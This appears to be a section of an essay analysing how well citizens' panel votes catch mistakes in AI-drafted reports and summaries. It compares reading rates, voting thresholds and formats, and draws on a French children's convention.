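Requiring only a bare majority does almost nothing to stop a flawed report. When 10% of members read the report, it loses only two or three votes and is practically certain to pass. Even when 80% read it, it passes about 90% of the time, because 30 members on average still approve it. Raising the threshold to 66% makes a flawed report much less likely to pass, but only if most members read it.

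The figure of 13 for unanimous approval depends on 10% of members reading the report. If only 0.2% read it, approval by all 50 is 1.05 times as likely for a sound report as for a flawed one, so the official learns no more from it than from a single approval when 10% read. The figure of over a billion isn't believable, because votes aren't independent. Members talk to one another, and some will go along with the majority. A secret ballot, as in Ireland, should reduce that conformity.

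A near-unanimous vote is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Ville de Paris' *Convention citoyenne sur la protection et les temps de l'enfant à l'école* (2026) states on its title page that members adopted the report unanimously with one abstention. They may have read every word and agreed with it, or trusted a text that broadly matched their discussions.

A count of refusals is more useful if the official knows roughly how many people would refuse even a sound report. Suppose each member has a 4% chance of refusing any report, perhaps because she dislikes its politics. If 10% of members read the report, a sound one would get two refusals on average and a flawed one 4.4. Three refusals would be about equally likely in both cases, so the official could learn almost nothing from them. Six would be about 12 times as likely if the report were flawed.

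The reasons for refusing are better still, because even one refusal that mentions the night bus gives the official something she can check herself, however few members read the report.

### Forecasts for four formats

The ranges below are judgments, because no study has tested any of these formats with a real panel. They assume that members broadly support the report and that about half of those who read a serious mistake notice it.

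| What members receive | Who reads it | The night bus mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Full report by email, then one vote | 5–25% read most of it | Someone probably notices, but the report passes |
| Full report with an hour to read, then one vote | 35–70% read most of it | Many notice, but the report may still pass |
| A 300-word summary, then one vote on the report | 50–85% read the summary and 5–20% most of the report | Depends on whether the summary mentions it |
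| 20 short recommendations, with a vote on each | 80–95% read each one | Members probably catch it and reject it |

For the emailed report, the low end of the range is close to the rate for online research volunteers. The high end allows for the members being more interested than those volunteers, but it is well below the rate participants in the Japanese genetic study reported, because self-reports tend to be too high. Even the low end could be too high, since in the fixed-time calculation people read only about 5% of a text this long.

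Even so, if 5% to 25% of members read the report, the chance that at least one of them notices the mistake about the night bus is at least 72%. The mistake would survive mainly because that person had no good way to tell the others. If the mistake were subtler and only one reader in ten would notice it, the chance would fall to 22% with 5% of members reading.

An hour of reading time should help a lot, but some members won't use all of it. Rowbotham and colleagues' volunteers stopped after about 13 minutes on average, which would be enough time to read about a third of the bus report. Members reading in the same room might keep reading longer, because stopping early would be more obvious.

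If half the members read the report and half of those refuse it, about 12 or 13 people vote no. The report still passes comfortably under a majority rule and probably under the 66% rule too. Because members vote once on the whole report, they must either accept the mistake or reject 19 good recommendations, so some who notice the mistake may approve the report anyway.

Separate votes remove that dilemma. At 50 words each, all 20 recommendations would take about four minutes to read. Separate votes also let members show where they disagree. In the French convention, 95.1% of voters backed a later start to the school day for older pupils, but only 69.5% backed stronger legal support for parents. One vote on the whole package would have hidden the difference.

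In this format, members may approve a recommendation without looking at the evidence behind it. They would notice a recommendation to scrap the night bus, but probably not a wrong passenger figure in the supporting text. Too many separate votes could also make people careless, as repeated prompts may have done with Anthropic's testers. However, voting on 20 recommendations the members have debated is much less repetitive.

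### When a machine also writes the summary

A summary can get far more people to read something, but they have to trust whoever chose what to include. A 300-word summary of the bus report has room for about 15 words on each recommendation and none for the evidence. If the summary leaves out the night bus, all 50 members could read every word of it and approve the report with the mistake still in it. They would then be as likely to approve a flawed report as a sound one.

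The AI system that wrote the report could easily repeat its mistakes in the summary. If it misunderstood the notes about the night bus, the summary might say the panel wanted the cut. Members would probably object to that, so a plainly wrong summary is safer than one that leaves out the night bus. AI checkers were also worse at finding omissions in doctors' notes than any other type of error.

A machine can also get the balance between views wrong without stating anything false. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the Habermas Machine represented majority and minority views fairly at first, but tended to give minority views too much weight after processing people's critiques. A member would struggle to notice this from the final statement alone, because she would need to know what everyone else had written.

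It would help if someone who attended the discussions chose the points for the summary. The organizers could also divide up the checking by asking each member to compare one recommendation and its supporting text with the panel's notes. Each member would then read about 500 words of the report, which would take about two minutes, in addition to the notes. Two or three people would check each recommendation. If each had a 50% chance of spotting a mistake, at least one would spot it 75% of the time with two checkers and 88% of the time with three. They could still miss contradictions between different parts of the report.

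### The case against the analogy

Someone who runs citizens' panels could reasonably object that consumers are the wrong comparison. Panel members have volunteered for long, serious work, heard from experts, argued with one another and decided what they want. By the time they vote, most of the report should be familiar, just as a patient who has had a good conversation with a surgeon may not need the consent form. The French members also rejected five of 25 proposals, so they weren't approving things automatically. The guarantors, who attended every session, were impressed by their commitment.

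Much of this is right. A reading rate of 0.2% would be far too low a forecast for people who have spent several weekends on a subject, and the forecasts above are much higher. Members can also give informed approval to the main ideas in a report without having read it.

Members know from the discussion what the panel decided, but not what the AI system wrote. A member who votes from memory is approving the report she expects. This does no harm if the draft matches the discussion, but if it doesn't, what she knows can't help her catch the difference unless she looks at the text.

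The rejected proposals don't settle the matter either, because members could have rejected them based on their titles and earlier debates. One proposal that passed was to apply and strengthen the existing law on children's screen time, but its text goes much further than its title suggests. It would ban advertising aimed at children on every kind of screen, require children's phones to be sold with restrictions already set up, and require users of social networks to label their content. A member could sincerely support the title without knowing any of this. Many members surely did know, since the text came out of their own discussions, but we can't tell how many from the 83.3% vote in favor.

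When the proposals came to a vote, 119 members were present and six others voted by proxy. The reading hour couldn't have helped those six, though they may have studied the drafts at home.

Commitment and expertise don't always make people read carefully. The guarantors saw the same committed members make only limited use of the position papers, and some programmers, doctors and lawyers sign off on machine-written work they haven't checked.

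Members need to look for mistakes themselves, even if other people also check the report. The French convention had a committee of five experts who checked the draft for factual errors, and members then voted on each suggested correction. A panel with an AI-drafted report should probably do the same. But the experts were looking for wrong figures and misused technical terms, and only the members could know what they had agreed, such as keeping the night bus.
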